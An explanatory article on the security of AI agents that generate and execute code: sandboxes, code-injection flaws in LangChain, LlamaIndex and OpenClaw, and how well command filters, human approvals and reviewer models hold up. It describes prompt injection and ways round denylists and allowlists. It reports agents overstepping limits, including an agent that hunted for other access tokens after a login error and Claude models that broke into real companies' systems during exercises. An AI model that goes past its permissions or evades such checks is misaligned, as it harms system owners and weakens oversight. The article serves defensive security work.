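# Running Generated Code: The Security of AI Agents That Write and Execute Programs

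## How AI agents come to run code written moments earlier

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by acting on a computer. It opens files, searches the web and runs commands, choosing each action based on the last result. Many agents act mainly by writing programs. The model produces a few lines of Python or a terminal command, and ordinary software runs them immediately, often before anyone has read them. This makes agents useful well beyond programming, because a computer can do almost anything that can be written as a program. It also means that the machine's safety depends on code whose content nobody knew in advance. Engineers therefore restrict what the code can do, using methods that differ considerably in what they stop and how often they fail.

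### Text that runs as code

Most software keeps instructions and data apart. A developer writes the instructions, tests them and ships them, and users supply the data afterwards. *Runtime evaluation* means running text as code while a program is already running, so that what arrived as data becomes instructions. Python can do it in two lines:

```python
text = "sum([120, 80, 45])"
print(eval(text))
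```

The first line only stores some text. The second passes that text to `eval`, which evaluates it as a Python expression, and the program prints 245. A related function, `exec`, runs whole statements, so it can define new functions or loop over files. Neither function checks who wrote the text. In *Dynamic code*, OpenMV warns people who program its small cameras that outside text passed to these functions can do anything the calling script could do, including deleting every file on the device. Ruf, Podoprigora and Zijlstra added a similar warning to Python's official documentation in *Add warning regarding the unsafe usage of eval and exec*.

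How bad that is depends on what the operating system allows the calling script to do. A *process* is a running program with its own share of memory, and its *privileges* are the actions the system allows it to take, such as reading a folder or installing software. On an ordinary computer, a process gets its privileges from the account that started it, so a script you start can open any file you can open. Some of those files may hold a *credential*, which is a password, key or login token that proves an identity to another system. Anyone with a copy can usually act as its owner from any machine, so access to one laptop can lead to access to a company's database.

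To reach the disk or the network, a program must send a request, known as a system call, to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which grants or refuses it. A *container* is a group of processes that has a separate view of the system (its own files, for instance) but shares the machine's kernel. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel, kept separate from the real computer by a program called a hypervisor. Engineers use both to build a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what the code inside can read, change or contact. The *host* is the machine, account or other program that the sandbox protects. An *escape* happens when code gains access that the sandbox should have denied.

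Code passed to `eval` runs inside the calling process, with access to that process's memory and any credentials in it. If the calling program instead writes the code to a file and starts a new process to run it, the result may be the same, but the new process can be isolated from the caller. Agents mostly use the second method.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and a separate program called the *harness* acts on it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a *tool call*, a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The harness carries out any tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries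 the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times for a single user request, and it ends when the model replies with a message and no further tool call.

Codex's basic tool takes a command, a working folder and a time limit, and starts a new process on the user's machine. Until then, the model's output is inert, like the first line of the Python example. Whatever the command prints, such as a web page, an error message or the contents of a file, also matters for security because it goes into the same prompt as the user's instructions and helps determine the next command.

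Some harnesses ask a person before each risky step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of these requests, and that many stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic responded by letting a second model approve them. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that this would be the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026. So for many users, no person looks at a command before it runs.

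### Fixed tools and written programs

In the older design, the developer writes every tool in advance, such as a function that looks up the weather or one that sends an email. The model picks a tool by name and fills in its inputs, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The agent can only do what these tools allow.

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing the list with Python. In its system, CodeAct, every action is a piece of code, and the model receives the result or the error message as its next input. Earlier researchers had used generated code to control robots and game characters, and CodeAct made it a general way for an agent to act. Because code has loops, conditions and variables, a model that writes Python can apply the same three tools to fifty files with one loop, while a model that works in JSON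 needs a new action for every file.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on 17 models. On tasks that needed only one tool call, where loops could not help, most models still did at least as well with code as with JSON or plain-text commands, which the researchers attributed to the amount of code in the training data. They then wrote 82 tasks that needed several tools and allowed ten turns for each. The strongest model, a GPT-4 version from late 2023, solved 74.4% of them with code, 53.7% with plain-text commands and 52.4% with JSON. With code, it also needed about two fewer turns on average. Code was best or tied for best for 12 of the 17 models. Most of the open models solved almost nothing in any format, so their results are of little use for comparing formats, and the best open model did slightly better with JSON.

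The tools in those tests were still functions that the researchers had prepared. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*. They built a system called LLM-in-Sandbox that gives the model just three tools: one runs any terminal command, one edits files, and one declares the task finished. The model works in a container with Python, a few scientific libraries and an internet connection, and can install whatever else it needs. In one chemistry task that supplied only the names of compounds, the model installed the Java language and then a converter that turns names into molecular structures.

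Cheng and colleagues compared seven models with and without the container on six kinds of task outside programming. With the container, GPT-5's score rose from 87.8% to 97.9% on competition mathematics but fell from 55.8% to 49.0% on medical questions. The smallest model's mathematics score fell from 46.0% to 32.5%, apparently because it explored the container without using it well. The models' instructions describe the environment as a safe, isolated space for free exploration, but free exploration is safe only while the isolation holds.

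Cost is the other reason to prefer code. Anthropic notes that each direct tool call takes a full pass through the model, and the results pile up in the prompt whether or not they are useful. In an example from Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, which checks 20 employees' expenses against their budgets, one script does all the lookups and returns only the names of those who overspent. On a benchmark with 75 tools, using code cut the billed input by about 38% with no loss of accuracy. On another, where each turn needed only one or two calls, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%. Developers who switch to code must also provide a sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which direct calls don't require, according to Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a guide to using code with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems.

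That extra work comes from the wider range of actions the agent can take. A security reviewer can read a list of twenty tools and consider how each could be misused. An agent with a terminal can do anything its account and credentials permit, including running programs it has yet to download. The list of tools limited what the agent could do, and without it the sandbox has to impose those limits.

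### One spreadsheet, step by step

Suppose that somebody asks for a summary of a sales spreadsheet. On the hosted service that Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documents, the request might go like this:

1. The user's application uploads the spreadsheet, and the service places it in a container on Anthropic's servers. No text from the model has run yet.
2. The model replies with a short Python script, and the service saves it as a file. Text has become action for the first time, though only in a small way. The permissions are those of the account inside the container.
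3. The model replies with a command to run the file. A *shell*, the program that interprets terminal commands, reads the command and starts Python, and Python reads the script. Text becomes action twice here, once in each interpreter, still under the container's account.
4. The script opens the spreadsheet, adds up some columns and prints the totals. If it asks for a column that does not exist, Python prints an error, and the model writes a corrected script.
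5. The service returns the printed lines to the model, which writes the summary. Nothing runs at this step, but words from the spreadsheet may now be in the prompt, where they can affect any later command.

The container has no internet access and only the libraries Anthropic installed. Each request gets a new container unless the developer asks to reuse an old one. A bad script can damage the uploaded copy of the spreadsheet but little else.

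On a laptop, the same script can be far more dangerous, because a harness without a sandbox runs it under the user's own account, where it can read the user's other documents and any saved credentials. Codex is stricter by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setup with the network off and an operating-system sandbox that typically limits the agent to the folder it is working in. The same limits apply to any program that a command starts, such as a package installer. On Windows, the stronger of two modes also changes the account that commands run under. *Codex CLI codex sandbox Subcommand* (2026), a guide to the feature, explains that Codex creates two extra local users and runs commands as one of them, with a firewall rule that blocks the offline user's outgoing traffic.

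These protections do not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. Hosted containers have a similar gap. When a script in Anthropic's container calls one of the developer's tools, the script pauses while the developer's program runs the tool outside the container and sends back the result. If the tool queries a company database, the query runs with that program's database credential, so the script can use the permissions of an outside account without leaving the container.

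### Where the harm comes from

Generated code may do damage because it is wrong, because an outsider has steered the model, or because the model has gone past the limits its user set in pursuing its task. A security boundary has to withstand different things in each case, even though the code can look much the same.

An agent can do damage by mistake, for example by confusing a shared resource with a test copy or misreading a vague request. In an example from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster, even though that job could have been somebody else's. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) also warns that unclear or badly worded requests can lead to dangerous actions without an attacker. To protect against mistakes, a boundary should keep valuable things out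 of reach, cap the time and memory that a runaway program can use, and leave some way to undo the damage. Fairly simple limits are enough, because the code isn't designed to get around them.

In *prompt injection*, a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Chhabra and colleagues distinguish a direct form, in which the attacker is the user, from an indirect one, in which the attacker controls a web page, file or database that the agent consults. A cell in the sales spreadsheet could hold such an instruction. They report that attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded about half the time against eight defences designed for the indirect form. Anthropic has since claimed much better results. Willison quotes Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, as saying that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", with the evaluations to follow. Even so, it seems prudent to build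 the boundary as though a stranger had written the code. It has to keep credentials and private data away from code that does not need them, and control *egress*, the network traffic leaving the sandbox, to prevent stolen data from being sent out.

In the remaining case, a model goes too far in trying to finish the job. One agent in Anthropic's log hit a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four far more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found that the models had acted recklessly and misread evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no sign of goals beyond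 the exercise. It believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

The runs in those incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A boundary therefore has to withstand a long search by a model that programs well and tries to work around each refusal. It must also be enforced by software that the model can neither edit nor persuade. Codex's harness describes the sandbox in the prompt, which helps the model plan its work, but the operating system blocks forbidden commands.

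## Where software turns model output into running code

Executing text as code was a security problem long before language models. Engineers call it *code injection* when data reaches an interpreter and is carried out as instructions. An *interpreter* here is any component that turns text or data into actions, such as a shell or Python's `eval`. *CWE-95*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers cases where a program takes input from elsewhere, fails to neutralise any code in it, and evaluates the result at runtime. MITRE first listed the weakness in 2006 and now marks it as often prevalent in AI software.

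One of MITRE's examples is a script that asks for a list of numbers and adds them up. Here are two ways to read such a list:

```python
numbers = eval(text)                         # runs whatever the text contains
numbers = [int(n) for n in text.split(",")]  # accepts only whole numbers
```

Both lines work for "4, 8, 15". If somebody types code that deletes files, the first line runs it and the second stops with an error. The second line is safe because the programmer knows exactly what a valid answer looks like. When an application asks a model for a program, almost any program could be a valid answer, so the application has no narrow format to check against.

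Using a model to generate code also makes it harder to see where the code came from, because an attacker's text in the prompt can lead to output that looks like the application's own code. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry on unchecked AI output, likens many of these flaws to second-order SQL injection, in which a program stores hostile text and later builds it into a database command. When the output goes straight to a component that runs code, MITRE advises analysts to record the flaw as ordinary code injection.

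### Interpreters that are easy to overlook

Searching a program's source for `eval` and `exec` finds only the most obvious interpreters. Several others do the same job under different names:

- A shell treats certain characters as instructions, so a file name that a program pastes into a command can start a second command.
- A query builder assembles database commands, usually in the language SQL, which can delete records as well as read them.
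- A template engine fills in the blanks in a web page, an email or a prompt. Many can also calculate expressions, so text that ends up in the template itself, instead of in a blank, may run as code. Template injection also figures in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.
- A deserialiser rebuilds a program's objects from a saved file. Some formats, including Python's pickle, let the file name functions to call along the way, so opening the file can run code.
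- A plugin loader brings in outside code by design, and it may run a plugin's set-up script before checking whether the user has allowed it.

A program can also combine a deserialiser with a plugin loader. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs a new skill by opening a pickled file from a public marketplace.

*When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), from the security company JFrog, examines Vanna.AI, a Python library that turns plain-English questions into SQL. The researchers expected to find problems in the SQL, but they found that after running a query, Vanna also prompted the model for Python code to chart the results and passed that code to `exec`. The charting prompt included the user's question and the generated SQL, so a carefully worded question could determine what Python ran. Charting was on by default,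 so a developer who only wanted answers from a database had also installed a way to run arbitrary Python, probably without realising it. Vanna's maintainer responded with a guide to securing the library.

### The LangChain Python tool

Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes a similar flaw and several attempts to fix it. The organisation, which tests consumer products, wanted to answer questions such as which lightweight snowblower it rated highest. It tried an agent from LangChain, a popular framework (a library of ready-made parts) for building applications on language models. The model wrote Python code to search a table of ratings, and a LangChain tool ran the code. Consumer Reports asked Include Security, a consultancy, to check the design.

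The source code that LangChain published for the tool is short, and it handles the model's text in four steps:

1. It strips spaces, backticks and the word "python" from the start of the text, and spaces and backticks from the end.
2. It splits what remains into separate Python statements.
3. It runs every statement except the last with `exec`.
4. It passes the last statement to `eval`, which can return a value to the model. If that fails, it runs the statement with `exec` instead, so a last line that fails halfway may run twice.

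The first step uses a function called `sanitize_input`, which only removes formatting, although sanitising in security usually means removing anything harmful. The function is needed because models tend to put code between rows of backticks labelled "python", which isn't valid Python syntax. A script that deletes every file on the server would pass through unchanged. The second step rejects text that isn't valid Python, but harmful code can pass this check too. The code then runs inside the application's own process, with all of its access.

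The public register of known vulnerabilities already listed the LangChain flaw as CVE-2023-39659, with advice to upgrade to version 0.0.325 or later. Include Security went through the project's history to find out what the upgrade had changed. An early patch to a related maths tool had replaced `exec` with `eval`, which stopped some of the known attacks, but an expression can also call functions that run system commands. Developers had then discussed a restricted form of Python, a container and WebAssembly (a format for running programs in isolation), but a bot closed three of these discussions after they went quiet. LangChain eventually moved the code to a separate package for experiments and described the change as a deprecation, but Include Security reported that the published demonstration of the flaw still worked.

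Anyone who relied on the register would have thought the problem was solved. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting langchain package* (2023), an entry in another vulnerability database, now carries a note that LangChain moved the code and that users of the experimental package may still be at risk. Consumer Reports reconsidered whether it needed a Python interpreter and began trying other approaches.

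The obvious attacker of the LangChain agent is the person typing the question, but HiddenLayer's *Exec on untrusted LLM output leading to arbitrary code execution* (2024) describes an attack that works even when the user is honest. LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to documents, had a feature called Evaporate that extracted chosen facts from a collection of texts. It showed the model some of the text, asked for a Python function to extract each fact, and passed that function to `exec` unchecked. A web page in the collection could hide an instruction telling the model which function to return. LlamaIndex's developers had left a comment in the code admitting to "security holes". They had also limited the function to one second, which stops an endless loop but leaves more than enough time to read a password file.

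### How common the flaw was in 2023 and 2024

In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) searched systematically for remote code execution (RCE) flaws in apps that use large language models. These flaws let an outsider run code of their choosing on someone else's machine. The researchers first posted their work in 2023 and later presented it at CCS, a leading security conference.

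Their tool, LLMSmith, started from functions that execute code, such as `exec`, `eval` and `subprocess.run`. It looked for every function that called them, then for the callers of those functions, and so on until it reached a public function that an application developer would use. One chain began with a LangChain function for asking questions about a table and ended in the same Python tool that Include Security examined. LLMSmith didn't track whether an outsider's text could reach the end of a chain, so the researchers checked that by hand. The tool found 51 chains in 11 frameworks, and 44 of them could run arbitrary code. In others, an outsider could not control the text that reached the last function, or the framework ran the code in a container.

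The researchers identified 20 vulnerabilities from these chains. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an outsider to read and write files. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 just by writing a prompt. In 11 cases the framework executed the model's code without any check. Five more were in two frameworks whose sandboxes either failed to work as intended or had gaps. Auto-GPT, which ran its Python in containers, was the only one of the 11 frameworks in which they found none, although other researchers had already found a way out of its containers.

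Liu and colleagues then tested 51 applications that were already online. They found 24 by searching GitHub for code that used vulnerable functions, and 27 through app directories and social networks, whose source code they could not see. In some applications, the model made up a plausible answer without running any code. To rule these out, the researchers asked for results that a model can't easily guess, such as the hash of a random string (a long number computed from the text), and 20 applications passed this test.

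| Result | Applications |
|---|---|
| Remote code execution | 16 |
| SQL injection only | 1 |
| Application did not work properly | 13 |
| Could not run code | 10 |
| Limited what users could type | 3 |
| Protected the code execution | 2 |
| Other or unknown reasons | 6 |

The researchers had picked applications that seemed likely to be vulnerable, so 16 out of 51 is a poor guide to AI applications in general. The more worrying result is that 16 of the 20 applications that could run code also let a stranger run commands. Fourteen of those 16 gave the researchers lasting control of the server, and four gave them full administrator rights. Seven of the 16 could be attacked without any special technique. For another seven, the researchers had to get the model to ignore its instructions or safety training, and for two they had to get around limits on the code itself. They succeeded much more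 often when they could read the source code, with 14 of 24 applications compared with 3 of 27 when they couldn't.

The two applications that protected their code execution ran Python in the user's browser, where an attacker could harm only their own machine. That approach is slow to load and supports fewer libraries, which may be why so few developers chose it. Many of the applications were experiments from the first rush to build on language models, so the results reflect that period better than current products.

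Framework developers confirmed 17 of the 20 flaws, mostly within days, but patches took much longer. Some application developers added protection within two hours of hearing from the researchers, while seven reports had received no reply by publication. The repairs often failed. LlamaIndex added a restricted evaluator, which Liu and colleagues bypassed through a third-party library. Langroid, another of the frameworks, later added a filter for dangerous expressions, and OSV's *Langroid has WAF Bypass Leading to RCE in TableChatAgent* (2026) reports a way to bypass it in versions up to 0.59.31.

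### An audit of OpenClaw in 2026

Frameworks such as LangChain provide components for developers, who decide what the finished application may do. OpenClaw is a complete assistant that people install on their own computers. It runs with its owner's full privileges and can use the shell, files, browser, saved credentials and messaging accounts. Zhang and colleagues audited the OpenClaw software around the model, including the code that builds prompts, runs tools, loads skills and checks permissions. They mention a similar assistant, Nanobot, but tested only OpenClaw.

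They began with the 602 security advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, about 40 a week. For 446 of these, they could recover usable source code from just before the fix. They sorted the flaws into five classes, according to where untrusted data met something powerful:

- prompt handling, where outside text enters the model's instructions or its stored memory;
- tool and skill execution, where data affects a shell command, a file path or the loading of a skill;
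- permission and isolation, where an action reaches further into the computer than it should;
- network and communication, where the program contacts the wrong address or leaks a secret in a log;
- authentication and authorisation, where the program fails to check who is asking.

The advisories' own labels are more specific. The most common was authorisation bypass, with 77, followed by path traversal (reaching files outside the intended folder) with 31 and command injection with 30. The project rated 12 of the flaws critical and 134 high.

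Command injection, the closest match to what LLMSmith looked for, accounts for only about 7% of the total. LLMSmith searched for nothing else, so this figure doesn't show that the older problem has become less common. It does suggest that a developer who secures every call to a shell or to `eval` still has most of the work left to do. OpenClaw has no boundary between its parts, so a missing check in one can expose everything the owner can access. A permission check that runs after the action it should have prevented is useless, even if the model behaved perfectly.

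Zhang and colleagues also tested whether software could find these flaws. They wrote extra rules for two widely used code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, based on advisories from before April. On the 217 later advisories, the extra rules raised Semgrep's detection rate from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. The scoring was lenient, because any warning in a file that the fix later changed counted as a detection, even if the warning was about something else. On OpenClaw's code as of June 2026, each scanner produced more than 3,400 warnings. One reviewer checked 50 of them and judged six correct.

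The rules did poorly on incomplete denylists, which are lists of forbidden things that lack a necessary entry. Such code looks correct to a scanner because nothing in it shows what the list should have contained. The better scanner caught only half of these flaws.

All of this comes from one program, and other assistants might do better or worse. It also covers only flaws that somebody had already found and reported. A project that publishes 40 advisories a week may be badly written or may have many people examining it, and the audit doesn't show which.

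### When running code is the product's purpose

The usual defence is to treat model output as untrusted. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, part of a list of security risks in AI applications, explains that a prompt can control the output, so passing it on unchecked resembles giving users indirect access to extra functions. MITRE advises keeping such output in a space without special privileges. LangChain's *Security policy* applies the same idea to permissions, saying that developers should assume a model may delete data if its database login allows deletion.

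Framework developers can reply that their tools are meant to run code. LangChain's *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains*, a note on a change to two features that generate code, makes a technical version of this argument. It says that LangChain's own safeguards could not replace a proper sandbox, which had to be outside the Python process, so users had to set it up themselves. LangChain also excluded its tools from a programme that paid for bug reports, because it expected developers to understand the security implications of their own code. LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2026, still excludes the experimental package, which it classes as non-production.

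A library can't reliably isolate the process it runs in. Running model output as code also isn't a vulnerability when developers use the library on their own laptops with their own requests and data, because they could have typed the same commands themselves.

The argument is much weaker when one person supplies the text and another owns the machine. The owners of the applications that Liu and colleagues broke into meant to run code that answered questions about data, not to let strangers take over the server. The argument also depends on developers knowing what they are installing, which is doubtful when a charting feature runs Python by default or when the public register lists a flaw as fixed.

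LangChain's table-reading agent now runs only if the developer turns on a setting called `allow_dangerous_code`. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-38459 Detail*, versions of LangChain's experimental package before 0.0.61 gave access to Python without asking developers to opt in, because an earlier fix was incomplete. The setting helps if the person who turns it on is also the one at risk. Langflow, a visual tool for building AI applications, had a component for asking questions about spreadsheets. Its developers had turned the setting on permanently in the source code, so the people running the server could not switch it off. Anyone who could send a message to an application with that component could run commands on its server. OSV's *Langflow has Remote Code Execution in CSV Agent* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

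In the notice that accompanies the setting, LangChain tells developers to use a sandbox and to keep untrusted input away from the agent. Developers can't keep untrusted input away from an agent that reads other people's spreadsheets or web pages, so its safety depends on the sandbox.

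## Checking generated code before it runs

A developer who doesn't want to rely entirely on a sandbox might inspect each program first and run only the safe ones. Mathematicians have proved that no automatic inspection can be right about every program, so agents use imperfect checks, whose error rates vary greatly from one test to the next.

### What no checker can decide

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever, a problem known as the halting problem. If such a program existed, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself finish and then does the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

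*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to almost any question about what programs do. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on a program's behaviour, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. According to the theorem, no program can decide a non-trivial semantic property correctly for every program. Whether a program deletes the user's files is one such property. A text search can check whether the code contains the word "delete", because that depends on the program's text rather than its behaviour.

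The proof turns a perfect checker into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose somebody had a checker that always knew whether a program would delete files. Take any program `P` and any input `x`, and build this:

```python
def wrapped():
    simulate(P, x)        # may never finish
    delete_all_files()    # runs only if the line above finishes
```

The simulation keeps `P` away from the real files, so `wrapped` deletes files exactly when `P` finishes on `x`. The checker could then determine whether `P` finishes from the text of `wrapped`, without running it, but Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. The same construction works for other properties if the last line is replaced. When a program that runs forever without doing anything lacks the property, the replacement is a program that has it; otherwise, the replacement is a program that lacks it.

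The theorem concerns what a program computes, so it covers file deletion only if requests to the operating system count as output. It also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, but far too many for a checker to examine.

The theorem does not rule out useful checkers. A *conservative* checker never passes a harmful program, but it also rejects some safe ones. For example, it might reject every script that contains a deletion command, even one that only deletes its own temporary files. Some narrower questions are also decidable, such as whether a program deletes anything in its first ten seconds, because one can run it in a sandbox for that long and watch.

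### Code that appears only at runtime

Runtime evaluation leaves a conservative checker with very little to work with. Take this complete program:

```python
eval(open("task.txt").read())
```

When a program runs code from a file, that file might contain simple arithmetic or a command that wipes the disk, and it might change after the check. Searching the program for dangerous words doesn't help, because those words may not appear until the program fetches or assembles them. *The Eval that Men Do* (Richards, Hammer and colleagues, 2011) points out that a checker that has to be safe must assume the worst about such code. It would therefore have to reject the program.

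To learn how much ordinary software depends on `eval`, researchers recorded how the most popular websites of March 2011 used the version in JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. They found it on 82% of the top 100 sites, which they browsed by hand, and on 50% of the top 10,000, which a program loaded for 30 seconds each. Across these visits and a third set that added random clicks, they recorded 550,358 calls to `eval`.

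The researchers also identified eight ways for a web page to turn text into running code. `eval` accounted for clearly less than half of the uses, so a filter that looked only for that name would have missed most of the code created at runtime. In the sessions conducted by hand, simpler features could have replaced about 76% of the evaluated text. The researchers had hoped to show that programmers could do without `eval`, but they concluded that their data did not support this.

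Websites from 2011 differ greatly from agents, but an agent's commands raise the same difficulty. A two-word command that runs a project's tests may start code that fills hundreds of files.

### Filters for shell commands

Agents that use a terminal often have a filter between the model and the shell. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes how the harness splits the model's text into separate commands and compares each with up to three lists. The harness refuses anything on the denylist, runs anything on the allowlist and sends the rest to a person or a second model.

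Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from public projects on GitHub. If a list blocked at least one way of performing an operation, such as reading a certain file, they assumed it was meant to stop that operation. A language model then proposed other ways, and the researchers tried each in a sandbox. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists left at least one way open. One project had blocked six common commands for printing files that hold credentials, but Linux has many other commands that can print them. To block an operation completely, the developers would have had to add 217 commands on average. A short denylist may still prevent some mistakes, since a model that makes one will probably try a common command first, but it offers little protection against someone looking for a way round it.

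With an allowlist, a command that the developer forgot goes to review instead of running. The weakness here is that the harness and the shell read the same text separately. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, examined eight coding agents, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found this design in all of them. The harness parses the command and makes a decision, then passes the original text to the shell, which parses it again. Li ran test commands through each agent's own checker and also through Bash, a widely used shell, in an isolated container. Comparing the checker's verdict with what the command actually did revealed 17 separate causes of failure. Li describes three places where approval and execution come apart:

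- **Parsing.** Shell grammar is full of special cases for quotation marks, escapes and nested commands. The checker may find one harmless command where the shell finds two.
- **Arguments.** Many programs that normally only read files can also write one, or start another program, if they receive certain arguments. The eight checkers passed between 9 and 47 of 55 such cases.
- **Confinement.** In Codex, a command that matched one of the user's allow rules ran without the operating-system sandbox, even in read-only mode. With the sandbox on and no such rules, none of the 55 cases left a lasting change.

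The same mistakes recur across the industry. *Bad Vibes*, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2026, listed 26 reports of command injection in 16 products. Seven had numbers in the public CVE register of vulnerabilities, although five of those entries were not yet public. Gemini CLI at first compared only the beginning of a command with its allowlist, so a second command attached to an approved one could run too. Google then changed the harness to parse the whole line and check every command in it. The check could still miss code in PowerShell, a Windows shell and full programming language, because some PowerShell expressions run code without counting as commands.

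The totals reflect where Ashkenazi and Tsukerman chose to look, so a product with four reports isn't necessarily worse than one with a single report. They warn that an agent with few CVEs probably has undiscovered flaws. Li counted 171 advisories about bypassed command approval published between July 2025 and October 2026, 113 of them about OpenClaw. OpenClaw's developers had fixed three allowlist flaws as separate bugs, but *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces all three to the assumption that parsing a command's text is enough to establish what it will do.

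Li's remedy is to parse the command only once. A program called ShellPlan accepts a strict subset of Bash, checks the arguments against a description of each permitted utility, and runs the resulting plan directly, without a shell. It let none of the 4,174 attack cases through. Like other conservative checkers, it also interfered with harmless work. Across ten models, agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan and 93 without it. Smaller models accounted for most of the drop, and the six leading ones still completed all 36 of their standard development tasks. ShellPlan's guarantees cover only utilities that somebody has described in advance.

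### Asking a person

A person can consider what the user wanted, which no list can do. But Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests, and by August 2026 they approved 97%, according to its announcement that automatic approval would become the default. When Claude Code presented a plan instead of a single command, users rejected it 39% of the time. This suggests that people do read some requests, but not those that arrive dozens of times a day.

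Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is only weak evidence by itself that users aren't paying attention. Anthropic therefore tested their attention directly. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

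These testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer with a production database, so the study may understate how careful people are when it matters. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue, and users' settings are further evidence of it. About half of active users of Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking them, and many of these rules covered every command starting with `python`, which allows any Python program to run.

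### Asking a second model

In Anthropic's automatic review system, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. For most other actions, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the output of its tools so that the explanations can't influence the decision and text from a hostile web page can't reach the reviewer directly. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass rechecks those actions.

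OpenAI's reviewer has a narrower job, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Codex can work freely inside its sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only requests to act outside it. In one of the independent tests, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests with clear goals but uncertain limits on what the agent was allowed to do.

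| Reviewer and test | Measured by | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 52 real cases of overreach and 10,000 ordinary actions | Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Anthropic | 5.7% | not applicable |
| Claude Code, ambiguous requests | Ji and colleagues | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Codex, synthetic overreach | Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% | about 0.9% of real requests |
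| Codex, synthetic prompt injection | Trębacz and colleagues | 0.7% | not applicable |

The 17% is the most realistic of these figures because it comes from actions an agent actually attempted. But it represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could easily be half or nearly double 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. On the same set of attempted actions, the first pass alone missed only 6.6%, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions.

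Ji and colleagues specifically tested this weakness, so their much higher figures don't contradict Anthropic's. The 70.3% miss rate covers only the 160 actions that reached the reviewer. Another 93 were edits inside the project, which skip review, and counting them raised the share of harmful actions missed to 81.0%. Codex's 0.7% miss rate covers only injections that try to run code, steal secrets or upload data. With deletion and tampering included, the rate was 9.8%, though OpenAI considers many of the extra misses too minor to block.

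Anthropic has improved its reviewer since those tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked it with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Anthropic also published the evaluation behind its claim to have mitigated nearly every prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, ran 720 attacks on each of three Claude models with automatic review, and none succeeded. In comparison, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its own reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated. The Claude result is little evidence of the reviewer's effectiveness, because even without it only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average.

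### Running the command before judging it

Like a filter, a reviewer that reads only the command cannot always tell what it will do. For example, `make clean` runs whatever commands a project's Makefile lists under "clean". Those commands may delete temporary files in one project, and the source code and its history in another.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, check a command by observing what it does in a trial run, which Rice's theorem does not rule out. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command with the network off, and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot.

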